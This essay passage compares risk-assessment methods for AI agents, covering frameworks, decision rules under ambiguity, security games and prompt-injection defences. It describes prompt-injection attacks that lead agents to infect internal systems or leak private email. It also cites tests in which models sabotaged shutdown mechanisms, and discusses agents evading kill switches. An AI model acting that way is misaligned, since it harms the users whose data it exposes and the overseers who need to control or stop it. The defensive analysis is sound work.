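In OWASP's example of tool misuse, an attacker feeds instructions to an agent that anyone on the internet can use. The agent, which has access to internal code-generation tools, acts on the instructions and infects internal systems.

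1. The CVSS score is 9.4, which leaves a gap of 10 − 9.4 = 0.6.
2. The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten features. It gets 1 for autonomy, tools, natural-language control, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, changing identities and work with other agents. It gets 0.5 for memory and 0.5 for self-modification. The total is 9 out of 10.
3. The threat multiplier is 0.97, because a working demonstration of the attack exists.
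4. The agent's features therefore add 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.52 points.
5. The mitigation factor is 1, for weak or no safeguards, so the final score is (9.4 + 0.52) × 1 = 9.9.

The calculation accounts for likelihood through how easy the attack is (part of CVSS) and how mature it is (the threat multiplier), but not for how often the attack happens. If nobody had ever demonstrated the attack, the multiplier would fall to 0.5 and the final score to 9.7, which is still "Critical". The multiplier matters more when the starting score is low. For an agent with faulty logs, which starts at 5.3, the same change lowers the final score from 8.3 to 6.8. OWASP's introduction to the method says that unpredictable agents require a shift from "exploitability" to "probability", but the formula doesn't include a probability.

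OWASP's strongest rating for safeguards multiplies the score by 0.67, so tool misuse falls from 9.9 to 6.6. A safeguard that stops 90% of attacks and one that stops 99.9% can both earn that rating, although the second leaves a hundredth as much expected harm. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and defends it by arguing that no mitigation can fully remove the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour. However, a company that takes a permission away from an agent can also recalculate the CVSS score, which may then drop much further.

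OWASP tells users not to average the scores and to treat scores within a severity band as equivalent. That is sensible, but at least seven of its ten core risks are rated Critical in the worked examples, so a company facing all seven can't use the scores to rank them. The ten features also don't include whether anyone can reverse the harm.

### Limits that an agent might get around

In February 2026 the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley published a profile that extends NIST's framework to AI agents. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), the profile grades agents from L0, under direct human control, to L5, where people only observe. Oversight increases with the grade, and agents at L4 or L5 need emergency shutdown, full activity logs and role-based permissions.

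Ranking agents by autonomy is awkward because an L5 agent that summarises public documents in a closed environment can do very little damage, while an L2 agent with access to production data might do a lot if the person approving its actions stops checking them carefully. IMDA counts autonomy as a likelihood factor for much the same reason. But the Berkeley guidance doesn't rely on autonomy alone. It also calls for real-time failure detection, particularly for agents that take high-stakes, irreversible actions, and strict containment where people can't see enough of an agent's reasoning to trust it.

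They add that an agent's risk is more than the sum of the risks of its functions, because capabilities can combine into new threats. Both rules start from a list of harms, and that list may leave out such threats.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) argues that several of these controls assume that the problem they are meant to solve won't arise. Checkpoints triggered by the number of tool calls or by time without supervision may come after the agent has made the decisions that matter. Shutting down an agent doesn't stop other agents to which it has delegated work. Fixed permissions don't suit an agent that selects new tools and requests new access as it works. The profile itself cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. These tests show that a kill switch can fail, though that isn't the rate for agents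 in ordinary use.

The criticism matters for both rules. A kill switch that works most of the time reduces expected harm. It reduces the worst case only if it also works when the agent tries to get around it and after the agent has passed its tasks to others. A limit on spending or permissions that a separate system enforces doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, so it can count fully under either rule.

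Some of the criticism of the profile seems too harsh. Stanford Law School describes its checkpoints as reviews after the fact, but PPC Land reports that the profile also calls for validating an agent's plans before it carries them out and human approval of any external communication. The Stanford author is also promoting a rival catalogue of 48 controls and gives no evidence that they work better in practice. Approval before sensitive actions and limits on spending are good ideas, but IMDA also recommends such approval, so the disagreement is smaller than the title suggests.

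### Capability thresholds

The companies that build the underlying models mostly use a different trigger, the capability threshold. Each threshold specifies a dangerous capability, and the developer commits to applying particular safeguards once a model has that capability or the developer can no longer rule it out.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the matching safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this threshold. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

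The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

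None of these thresholds requires a developer to estimate how many times a year anyone would cause the harm, although the expected-harm rule depends on that number.

Likelihood still affects this guidance, though less visibly. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which rules out scenarios that seem too remote. Anthropic's weapons threshold also depends partly on likelihood. Experts could already build some of these weapons, and a model that helps beginners build them would increase the number of people who might try. The developers don't give a number for that increase.

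They do this for a practical reason: a developer can test before release whether a model can plan an attack, but can't observe how often people will use it for one. Anthropic has since moved some way towards assessing risk as a whole. The third version of its policy, from February 2026, adds regular reports on the overall level of risk once safeguards are in place.

Capability thresholds are of limited use to a company deciding how to protect a customer-service agent. They concern catastrophes for society, which are far more severe than the deletion of one company's database. An agent could have permission to delete the company's backups even if its model stayed below every threshold.

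### Intolerable risk

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an earlier paper that shares several authors with the Berkeley profile, proposes thresholds for risk itself. It starts from a promise that 16 AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit to say at what point a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately mitigated it. The paper covers eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption.

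In principle this differs from a capability threshold, because risk also depends on who uses a model and for what. A model with a dangerous capability might be tolerable in a locked laboratory, while a much weaker model might not be if hundreds of millions of people used it. In practice data is scarce for everyone, and the Berkeley paper recommends thresholds that are "good, not perfect", with margins of safety for what nobody can yet estimate. For several of the risks, applying these thresholds still means testing what a model can do.

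The agent profile applies the idea to organisations. According to Speeki's *Mapping your AI risk landscape*, the profile has tiers of tolerance below the intolerable line, and organisations should also consider how low-risk actions add up at scale. A capability threshold doesn't capture this accumulation. If the invented company served 100 times as many customers, it might make 20,000 wrong refunds a year and lose $10m, five times the cost of the data leak, even though no single refund would be any worse than before.

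A company could use both rules this way, first dealing with anything above the line, however unlikely, and then ranking everything below it by expected harm. The main difficulty is deciding where the line goes. The invented company, for example, would have to decide whether a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $50m is above it.

### The documents compared

| Document | Stated rule | Applied rule | Irreversible actions |
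|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probability combined with severity | Type of use, or training computation for the largest models | Reversibility is one test for adding a use to the high-risk list |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Probability combined with size of consequences | Each organisation sets its tolerance, but halts if catastrophic risks are present | No separate trigger |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Low-risk tasks only; classify by impact, likelihood and reversibility | Mostly impact and reach, until testing improves | Human approval |
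| IMDA | Likelihood and impact | Both for choosing uses, then limits on reach | Human approval |
| Khoo and colleagues | Impact and likelihood | A minimum score on both, so rare disasters can drop out | Human confirmation, if the relevant risk passes the filter |
| Berkeley agent profile | Tiers of tolerance below an intolerable line | Oversight by autonomy, plus containment | Real-time failure detection when stakes are high |
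| OWASP | Severity, amplified by the agent's features | Mostly severity; frequency doesn't count | Not among the ten features |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks | Safeguards at set capability levels | Severity and plausibility, with little or no estimate of frequency | OpenAI tracks only severe harms that are immediate or beyond remedy |
| Berkeley intolerable-risk paper | Limits on risk itself | Largely capability tests with safety margins | Prevention beforehand in preference to mitigation afterwards |

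## How should one choose when no probability can be trusted?

The invented company should buy the permission removal before the refund check if the yearly chance of deletion is above 0.16%. Suppose its managers ask two engineers to estimate that chance. One says 0.01%, because the agent's normal work never involves the backups. The other says 0.2%, because an attacker could steer the agent towards them. Both have a point, no existing record would show who is right, and the managers have no reason to trust one engineer more than the other.

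Decision theorists call this ambiguity, a state of knowledge in which nobody can defend a single probability. The managers can still work out how much expected harm each safeguard would leave, in thousands of dollars a year:

| Safeguard | If the chance is 0.01% | If the chance is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Refund check | 65 | 160 |
| Leak filter | 125 | 220 |
| Permission removal | 140 | 140 |

The refund check, for example, leaves $20,000 from wrong refunds, $40,000 from data leaks, and either $5,000 or $100,000 from deletion.

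### Ellsberg's urns

Some theorists deny that ambiguity needs special treatment. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they assigned a probability to every event. On this view, the managers should keep thinking until they reach a probability they are willing to act on, and then minimise expected harm.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, challenged this with some simple bets. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer to draw from the first urn either way. No probability of drawing red from the second urn fits these preferences. People who prefer the first urn when betting on red must think red has less than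 a 50% chance in the second. By the same reasoning, they must think black has less than a 50% chance there too, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

Ellsberg called such behaviour "deliberate and orderly" and thought that many reasonable people had no wish to change it. Critics consider it a mistake. They argue that anyone who flips a fair coin to choose the colour has exactly a 50% chance of winning from the second urn, whatever it contains, so there is no reason to pay to avoid that urn. The company can't remove its uncertainty this way. If it flips a coin to choose between the refund check and the permission removal, its expected loss is still $102,500 at one rate and $150,000 at the other.

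The game theorist Binmore points out that Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to apply his own theory of expected utility outside what he called a small world. It is unclear how complicated a world must be before it stops being small, but the world of an agent that reads messages from strangers is plausibly complicated enough.

### Dominance

The first step needs no probabilities at all. Write L(a, s) for the loss from option a in state s, where a state is one way the world might be. Here there are two states, one for each engineer's figure. Option a dominates option b if

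L(a, s) ≤ L(b, s) in every state, and L(a, s) < L(b, s) in at least one.

The economists Dominitz and Manski report in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that researchers essentially agree on discarding dominated options. The refund check leaves $60,000 less harm than the leak filter at both rates, so the leak filter is dominated and can be discarded.

This result depends on the estimated 2% chance of a leak. If the chance were above 8%, halving it would save more than the refund check does, so the leak filter would stay on the list.

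### Five ways to choose among the rest

The refund check is better at the lower rate and removing the permission is better at the higher rate, so neither option dominates the other. Each rule below reduces an option's possible losses to one number, again in thousands of dollars, and the company picks the option with the smallest number.

| Rule | Number to minimise | Refund check | Leak filter | Permission removal |
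|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax loss (Wald, 1950) | maxₛ L(a, s) | 160 | 220 | **140** |
| Minimax regret (Savage, 1951) | maxₛ [L(a, s) − min_b L(b, s)] | **20** | 80 | 75 |
| Hurwicz weighting (1951) | α × maxₛ L(a, s) + (1 − α) × minₛ L(a, s) | 65 + 95α | 125 + 95α | 140 |
| Equal weighting (Laplace, 1774) | average of L(a, s) over the n states | **112.5** | 172.5 | 140 |
| Worst expected value (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) | largest expected loss over a set P of probabilities | 160 | 220 | **140** |

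Under minimax loss, the company looks only at the worst state for each option and buys the permission removal. This saves $20,000 a year compared with the refund check if the true rate is 0.2%, but costs $75,000 a year if the rate is 0.01%, and that cost does not factor into the choice under minimax loss.

Savage, who criticised minimax loss as too pessimistic in a review of Wald's book, proposed minimising the largest regret instead. The regret of an option in a given state is its loss minus the smallest loss that any option would have produced there. The refund check has no regret at the lower rate and $20,000 at the higher one. Removing the permission has a regret of $75,000 at the lower rate and none at the higher one. The company therefore buys the refund check, because its largest regret is smaller. Manski (2026) notes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*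 that people sometimes confuse minimax loss with minimax regret, although the two rules lead to the same choice only in special cases.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested giving the worst case a weight α between 0 and 1 and the best case the remaining weight. Setting α to 1 gives minimax loss. The company buys the permission removal only if 65 + 95α is more than 140, which requires α to be above about 0.79. Binmore argues that anything but equal weights is irrational. With equal weights, the company buys the refund check.

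Equal weighting treats the two states as equally likely because the managers have no reason to favour either. The average chance of deletion is then 0.105%, below the break-even figure. Equal weighting and minimax regret always agree when there are only two options and two states, so their agreement here doesn't strengthen the case for the refund check.

### Between the worst case and the average

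In the table, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's rule gives the same numbers as minimax loss because each state is already a probability. Their rule is much less extreme than the worst-case rule applied to actual outcomes. Under that worst-case rule, the company would pay up to $48m a year to remove the permission. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, using the engineers' two figures, it would pay up to $100,000, the expected harm from deletion at the higher rate. If both engineers put the chance of deletion below one in a billion, it would pay less than five cents.

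The expected-harm rule and the worst-case rule are the two ends of one scale. The company minimises expected harm if the set P contains a single probability, and minimises its largest loss if P contains every possible probability, including certainty of the worst outcome. Most companies are somewhere in between, since they know something about their agents but not enough to settle on a single probability.

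Ellsberg's bettors fit this description. If the share of red balls in the second urn could be anything from 40% to 60%, the lowest expected winnings from betting on either colour are $40, compared with $50 from the first urn.

The drawback is that the choice between the two remaining safeguards depends only on the upper end of the range. If the highest credible chance of deletion is 0.15%, the company buys the refund check, and if it's 0.17%, the company buys the permission removal. Managers who couldn't agree on a best guess now have to agree on the highest chance they take seriously, which may be harder. Ten years without a deletion gives a 95% upper bound of 26%, and if they used that figure, the permission removal would be better by about $13m a year.

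### The list of states

Rules that avoid probabilities still need a list of states, and equal weighting is especially sensitive to how someone divides those states. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives an example with gains instead of losses. One option pays 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, while another pays 1 in the first and 7 in the second. Their averages are 5 and 4, so the first option ranks higher. If someone splits the second state into two with the same payoffs, the averages become 4 and 5, and the second option ranks higher.

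The company could do this by accident. Suppose the second engineer lists four ways for an attacker to reach the backups and treats each as a separate state with a 0.2% yearly chance. Four of the five states are now bad, the refund check leaves $141,000 on average, and removing the permission is better by $1,000.

A range causes similar trouble. Suppose the managers know only that the chance is between 0.01% and 1% a year. If they treat every rate in that range as equally likely, the average is about 0.5%, and they should remove the permission. They could just as well describe the range as one deletion every 100 to 10,000 years and treat every interval as equally likely. The average chance is then about 0.05% a year, and they should buy the refund check.

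Hurwicz wanted a rule whose rankings wouldn't change when a state was split into several. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, gives a simplified version of his theorem. It assumes that preferences are consistent, that an option that does better in every state ranks higher, that it doesn't matter which state brings which payoff, and that merging two states makes no difference if each option has the same payoff in both. Together these conditions imply that only an option's best and worst cases can affect its ranking. An option that loses $50m in one state out of 100 and nothing in the others then ties with one that loses $50m in 99 states and nothing in the last. That seems absurd, but anyone who objects that 99 states are likelier than one has begun to assign probabilities.

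Leaving states out matters under every rule. If the company lists only the 0.01% figure, the refund check dominates the permission removal, so every rule selects the check. Dominitz and Manski call this kind of unsupported confidence "incredible certitude". They use "nihilist" for someone who makes the opposite mistake of keeping states that credible information rules out. They think drawing up a realistic list is the part of the problem that takes intelligence, but they admit that "realistic" is hard to define.

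### The list of options

Regret compares each option with the best one available, so an option's regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose the second engineer's figure is 0.35% instead of 0.2%. The permission removal now has the smaller maximum regret, so the company should buy it. Then a vendor offers a second agent to review the first one's work. The reviewer cuts the losses from refunds and leaks to $20,000 a year, but it needs the same permissions as the first agent, so the chance of deletion doubles.

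| Option | Harm left at 0.01% | Harm left at 0.35% | Greatest regret before the offer | Greatest regret after the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund check | 65 | 235 | 95 | 95 |
| Permission removal | 140 | 140 | **75** | 110 |
| Reviewing agent | 30 | 370 | – | 230 |

The company should still reject the reviewing agent, because that option has the largest maximum regret of the three. But because it was offered, the company should now choose the refund check instead of removing the permission.

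In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff called this a very serious objection to minimax regret. Comparing the options two at a time doesn't solve the problem, because with three or more possible states of the world, each option can lose to one of the others.

One can defend the switch in two ways. If the true rate is 0.01%, a company that removes the permission gives up $110,000 a year compared with the reviewing agent, and caring about that isn't obviously irrational. A new option is also sometimes evidence about the states. If the company's cloud provider starts selling protection against deletion, the managers might reasonably conclude that deletions are more common than they thought. Neither defence helps much against a manager who adds a decoy to the list to get the refund check chosen.

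Minimax regret also has an advantage when a company can split its choice. Manski shows that a planner who can give different treatments to different people should often do so under this rule, because splitting limits the damage from either mistake. A chain of 100 shops, each with its own agent and data and the same figures as the invented company in the original example, would remove the permission in about 21 shops and install the refund check in the other 79. This would lower its greatest regret from $20,000 to about $15,800 a shop. Under minimax loss, the chain would remove the permission everywhere. The invented company has one agent and one database, so it can't split its choice.

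### Why no rule passes every test

Perhaps a better rule would avoid all these problems. The mathematician John Milnor studied the question in *Games Against Nature* (1951), by listing conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and checking which rules meet them. Six of Milnor's conditions are enough to show the difficulty:

1. The rule ranks all the options in a consistent order.
2. Renaming the options or the states changes nothing.
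3. An option that is better in every state ranks higher.
4. Adding an option doesn't change the order of the others.
5. Adding the same amount to every option's loss in one state changes nothing.
6. Listing a state twice changes nothing.

Only equal weighting meets the first five, and equal weighting fails the sixth. No rule can therefore meet all six.

Minimax loss and the Hurwicz weighting fail the fifth condition. Suppose the managers learn that, if the lower rate is the true one, the company will also lose $100,000 a year to outages whatever it buys. The refund check now leaves losses of $165,000 at the lower rate or $160,000 at the higher, and the permission removal leaves $240,000 or $140,000. The choice under minimax loss switches from the permission removal to the refund check, although neither safeguard's effectiveness has changed. Minimax regret meets the fifth condition but fails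 the fourth, as the example of the reviewing agent showed.

Giving up the fifth condition seems like an easy way out, but Gustafsson proves that the conflict remains if the third is slightly stronger, so that an option ranks higher when it is never worse and sometimes better. The proof needs only three options, with these gains:

| Option | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
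| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

X has the same payoff in states 2a and 2b, and so does Y. Merging the two states leaves X with payoffs of 2 and 1 and Y with payoffs of 1 and 2, so X and Y tie. Y and Z also tie, because they have the same three payoffs in a different order. X should therefore tie with Z, but Z is never worse than X and is better in state 2a.

Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule is problematically sensitive to how one divides up the states, so this is no special reason to reject equal weighting. The worst-case rule violates the stronger dominance condition, so once the company has removed the permission, the rule counts even a free leak filter as no improvement. The company should fix this by discarding dominated options before applying the rule.

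### Harsanyi's objection

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, attacks maximin, which is minimax loss stated in gains. Suppose you live in New York and have two job offers, a dull and badly paid one there and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job you would have to fly there tomorrow, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death, which is worse than having a poor job. Under maximin you would therefore have to stay in New York, however safe the flight and however much you wanted to go, and you could never cross a street either.

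Harsanyi thinks it is irrational to base behaviour entirely on "highly unlikely unfavorable contingencies", however small their probability. At the invented company, a worst-case rule would rule out any improvement to the agent that required keeping the permission, even one worth $40m a year, because deletion would remain possible.

The example leaves out the chance that someone who takes the local job in New York is hit by a car. Death is therefore the worst outcome of both jobs, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Likewise, if ransomware or a careless administrator could also destroy the company's data, the worst case after removing the permission is still $50m, and the worst-case rule no longer favours removing it. In practice, the rule can fail by giving no guidance at least as easily as by forbidding everything.

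Harsanyi was criticizing the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice uses maximin, the worst-case rule, to choose the basic rules of a society. In one of Harsanyi's moral examples, maximin would require a doctor with one dose of an antibiotic to give it to a patient dying of cancer instead of one who would recover fully with it. Rawls answered that "maximin is a macro not a micro principle", meant for the structure of society and not for doctors. He also required special conditions for using it, including a lack of reliable probabilities. Harsanyi replied that a government dividing medical resources among several hundred thousand patients faces the same choice as the doctor, and asked how many people a decision has to affect before the principle changes. Anyone who wants the worst-case rule for society-wide disasters but not for one company's database has to answer a similar question.

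A better reply is that Harsanyi's everyday examples involve risks whose odds are roughly known, such as plane crashes. Nobody knows how often the invented company's agent would delete its data, and a rule that is foolish when the odds are known might be sensible when they aren't. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule makes this distinction precise. Under it, you take the Chicago job because every credible estimate of the chance of a crash is tiny. The objection applies only if somebody insists on including large probabilities in the set of estimates without evidence for them.

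Harsanyi would probably say that this concedes the point, because the choice depends on probabilities again. He accepted maximin as a useful approximation that requires less detailed information, but argued that it gives reasonable answers only where expected utility gives nearly the same ones. His argument seems right when people can estimate the probabilities. It is harder to apply to the two engineers, because the company has two estimates of expected harm for each safeguard, and they favor different choices.

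### Picking a rule

Dominitz and Manski write that decision theory doesn't rank any of these rules as more intelligent than the others. They doubt that the current machine-learning approach to AI will settle the choice, though they don't rule out that some other form of intelligence might. No rule meets all of Milnor's conditions, so more computing power can't produce one, but a very capable system might still find a convincing reason to give up one of the conditions.

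A company can also combine the rules. In 1952 the statisticians Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed setting a limit on the greatest expected loss, then choosing the option within that limit that does best on the most likely estimate. If the managers' best guess is 0.1%, the refund check leaves $110,000 and beats the permission removal. The refund check's greatest expected loss is $160,000, so a limit of $170,000 allows it and a limit of $150,000 rules it out. Setting the limit takes as much judgement as setting Hurwicz's α, but managers will probably find a dollar amount easier to debate.

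The choice of rule may matter less than whether this company could survive the loss. If the company is worth $60m and measures losses by the logarithm of its wealth rather than in dollars, a 0.2% chance of deletion is as bad as a certain loss of about $215,000. The refund check then leaves the equivalent of about $71,000 or $275,000, compared with $140,000 for the permission removal. Minimax regret and equal weighting now favour the permission removal, as minimax loss already did. The Hurwicz rule also favours it if the worst case gets more than about a third of the weight.

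## Does an attacker who picks the target favour the worst-case rule?

Both engineers assumed that the chance of deletion depended on the agent and not on the company's other safeguards. That is reasonable for disk failures and for most of an agent's own mistakes. But an attacker can see what the company has protected and attack something else, so the likelihood of each harm depends partly on which safeguards the company buys.

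### One guard, two buildings

Suppose one guard has to protect two buildings. A successful attack costs $100,000 at the large building and $10,000 at the small one, and an attack fails if the guard is there. In the past, 95% of attacks were on the small building. Without a guard, attacks on the small building would contribute 0.95 × $10,000 = $9,500 to the expected loss per attack, and attacks on the large one 0.05 × $100,000 = $5,000. A company that minimises expected harm using those frequencies puts the guard at the small building and expects to lose $5,000 per attack. The attacker notices this and attacks the large building, so the company loses $100,000.

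Keeping the guard at the large building is much better, because the attacker can then take only 10. The company can do slightly better still if the guard picks a building at random each night. If the guard is at the large building with probability q, then

expected loss from an attack on the large building = 100(1 − q)

expected loss from an attack on the small building = 10q

A well-informed attacker picks the target with the greater expected loss. The company does best by making the two expected losses equal, which happens when q = 10/11, or about 91%. The expected loss is then about 9.1 whichever target the attacker picks.

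In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in every finite two-player game where one side's loss is the other's gain, the lowest expected loss the defender can guarantee equals the highest the attacker can guarantee. Here the attacker can guarantee an expected loss of 9.1 by choosing the large building one time in 11.

An attacker who played perfectly would choose the small building 91% of the time, close to the 95% in the incident record. The record may therefore show only that somebody used to guard the large building well, which is a problem for anyone who relies on such records.

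The game supports the worst-case rule less than it might seem to. The 9.1 caps only the expected loss, and on one night in 11 the large building is unguarded and the company could lose the full 100. To minimise its largest possible loss, the company would have to guard the large building every night. The expected-harm rule would also have worked with a better forecast, since guarding the large building leaves less expected harm whenever more than one attack in 11 will target it. The company's mistake was to keep using the old 5% figure after changing the defences that had produced it.

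The random split is a good precaution if the company isn't sure that the attacker will react. It raises the expected harm per attack from 5 to 9.1 if the attacker keeps to old habits, but it lowers expected harm overall if there is more than about a 4% chance that the attacker will switch to the large building.

### Attackers with aims of their own

Researchers call this kind of problem a Stackelberg security game. The defender commits to a way of dividing its guards, and the attacker then observes how likely each target is to be guarded and picks the best one. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) lists several real uses. Los Angeles International Airport began using such a program in 2007 to randomise checkpoints on its access roads, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service has used one since 2009 to assign marshals to flights.

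The minimax split is the defender's best commitment if every loss to the defender is an equal gain to the attacker. But *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) points out that the games used in practice don't meet this condition, because attackers may also care about the cost of an attack or the publicity it brings.

Suppose the attacker is a thief who can sell the contents of either building for the same price. The thief will go wherever the guard is less likely to be, so the company can divide the guard's time almost evenly, with slightly more at the large building, and expect to lose about 5 at the small one. If the attacker turns out to be a vandal who wants to do as much damage as possible, the expected loss under the same division is 50. Knowing what the attacker wants is valuable, but a company that guesses wrong would have done better with the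 minimax split.

Korzhyk and colleagues also found that many of their results fail when an attacker can hit several targets at once. This matters for software, where repeating an attack may take almost no effort. If someone attacks both buildings every night, the company loses 10 a night with the guard always at the large building and about 18 with the random split. Under both rules, the company then keeps the guard at the large building.

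### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

Several methods for protecting US infrastructure against terrorism have scored targets with the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Risk can be calculated as threat (the probability that someone attacks) times vulnerability (the probability that an attack succeeds) times consequence (the resulting loss). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised the practice of assigning a probability to an intelligent opponent's actions instead of working out how that opponent would adapt. If the guard always stays at the small building, the formula gives the large building a risk of 0.05 × 1 × 100 = 5. The true figure is 100, because the attacker will respond by choosing the unguarded large building, which raises the threat there from 0.05 to 1.

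Cox also objected that the formula ignores correlations between the three factors, that the resulting risks can't simply be added, and that the scores don't show how to divide a budget. Cox favoured a two-level alternative. The analyst works out the attacker's best reply to each action the defender could take, and the defender then chooses the action that leaves the smallest loss after that reply. The 91% split was calculated this way.

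Even an accurate probability can mislead a defender if the attacker knows more than the defender does. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker choosing between two cities, where a successful attack on either would kill a million people. An attack has a 30% chance of success in the first city and 60% in the second. The defender can protect one city heavily, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 in either city. These probabilities seem to favour protecting the second city heavily. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on the second city would work, and attacks the first if it wouldn't, protecting only the second city saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting both saves 576,000.

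Past success rates can also be misleading. In another of their examples, one type of attack succeeded 46% of the time and a second type only 11%, even though the second was about twice as likely to succeed when elite and ordinary attackers were counted separately. The first type had the higher overall rate because elite attackers had carried out most of those attacks, while ordinary attackers had carried out nearly all of the second type. A defender comparing the overall rates would naturally strengthen the defences against the first type, which would make matters worse if it pushed attackers towards the second.

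Defenders of the formula answered that toy examples don't show how the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right, but a counterexample shows only that the formula can misdirect money, not how often it does. Brown and Cox's practical advice amounts to applying Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to all the attack probabilities that fit what the defender knows.

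### Prompt injection

Prompt injection lets an attacker take control of an AI agent without breaking into any system, by hiding instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent reads.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues that developers may never fully fix prompt injection. He compares it with SQL injection, an older problem in which attackers got databases to treat data as commands. Programmers can solve that problem by sending the commands and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. But a language model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text, and predicts what comes next. Developers can train the model to give priority to their instructions, or mark the email as data, but these methods only make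 it less likely that the model will follow instructions in the email.

David C, a technical director at the NCSC, calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that an attacker who deceives the agent can use all its tools, and to restrict those tools with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. An organisation that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to do without the model. The NCSC still recommends reducing the likelihood of a successful attack by making attacks harder and watching for failed ones.

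The argument is about current language models, and a different design might keep instructions and data apart. Even if prompt injection is never fully fixed, it could succeed very rarely. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, highlighted test results from July 2026 that show rapid improvement. The last column below gives the success rate for 15 attempts if they were independent.

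| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Repeated attempts help the attacker less than they would if each attempt were independent, perhaps because some of the test scenarios are much harder than others. They still multiply the success rate by six to eleven. A company that uses 0.2% as its likelihood assumes that each attacker tries once, but the attacker decides how many times to try.

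The programmer Simon Willison draws a harsher conclusion, that a filter which catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1% and needs to succeed only once. He is right if attempts take almost no effort or money and one success does all the damage, but his conclusion is too strong if attempts take more effort or money, or if each success exposes only a little.

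### Limits that need no likelihood

Under the principle of least privilege, a company gives each agent only the permissions its task requires. For example, an agent that answers customers does not need permission to delete backups, so the company removes that permission.

The invented company's estimate for deletion is already close to the break-even figure, so one extra deletion by attackers about every 1,700 years would be enough to make removing the permission the better choice. Attackers might then steal customer data instead, but the company would lose $2m rather than $50m.

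The NCSC passes on a stricter version of the principle, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When an agent reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An agent that reads a customer's message could therefore open only that customer's records. A customer could no longer cause the $2m leak through a message, however easily they could deceive the agent. But customers can't pay themselves refunds, so the agent couldn't either, and paying refunds is a large part of its job. The company would probably make an exception for small refunds and cap them.

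Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is looser. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input that the company can't trust.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant with all three properties could read a hostile message, collect private emails and send them to the attacker. Removing any one property prevents this attack. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or get a person's approval before sending anything to a new recipient. An agent that needs all three properties must have human approval or another reliable check on its actions.

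The invented company's agent reads customers' messages, opens their records and pays refunds, so it has all three. A person could approve each refund, or ordinary software could confirm that the order exists and that the refund doesn't exceed the price. Neither check requires estimating how often attacks succeed, though someone still has to judge which inputs are untrustworthy and which data is sensitive.

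The Rule of Two protects much less against deletion. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can access and change production systems. The agent complies with the rule because the company filters what the agent reads, but it could still wipe a database by mistake, much as the agent at PocketOS did. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and that people sometimes approve warnings without reading them. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

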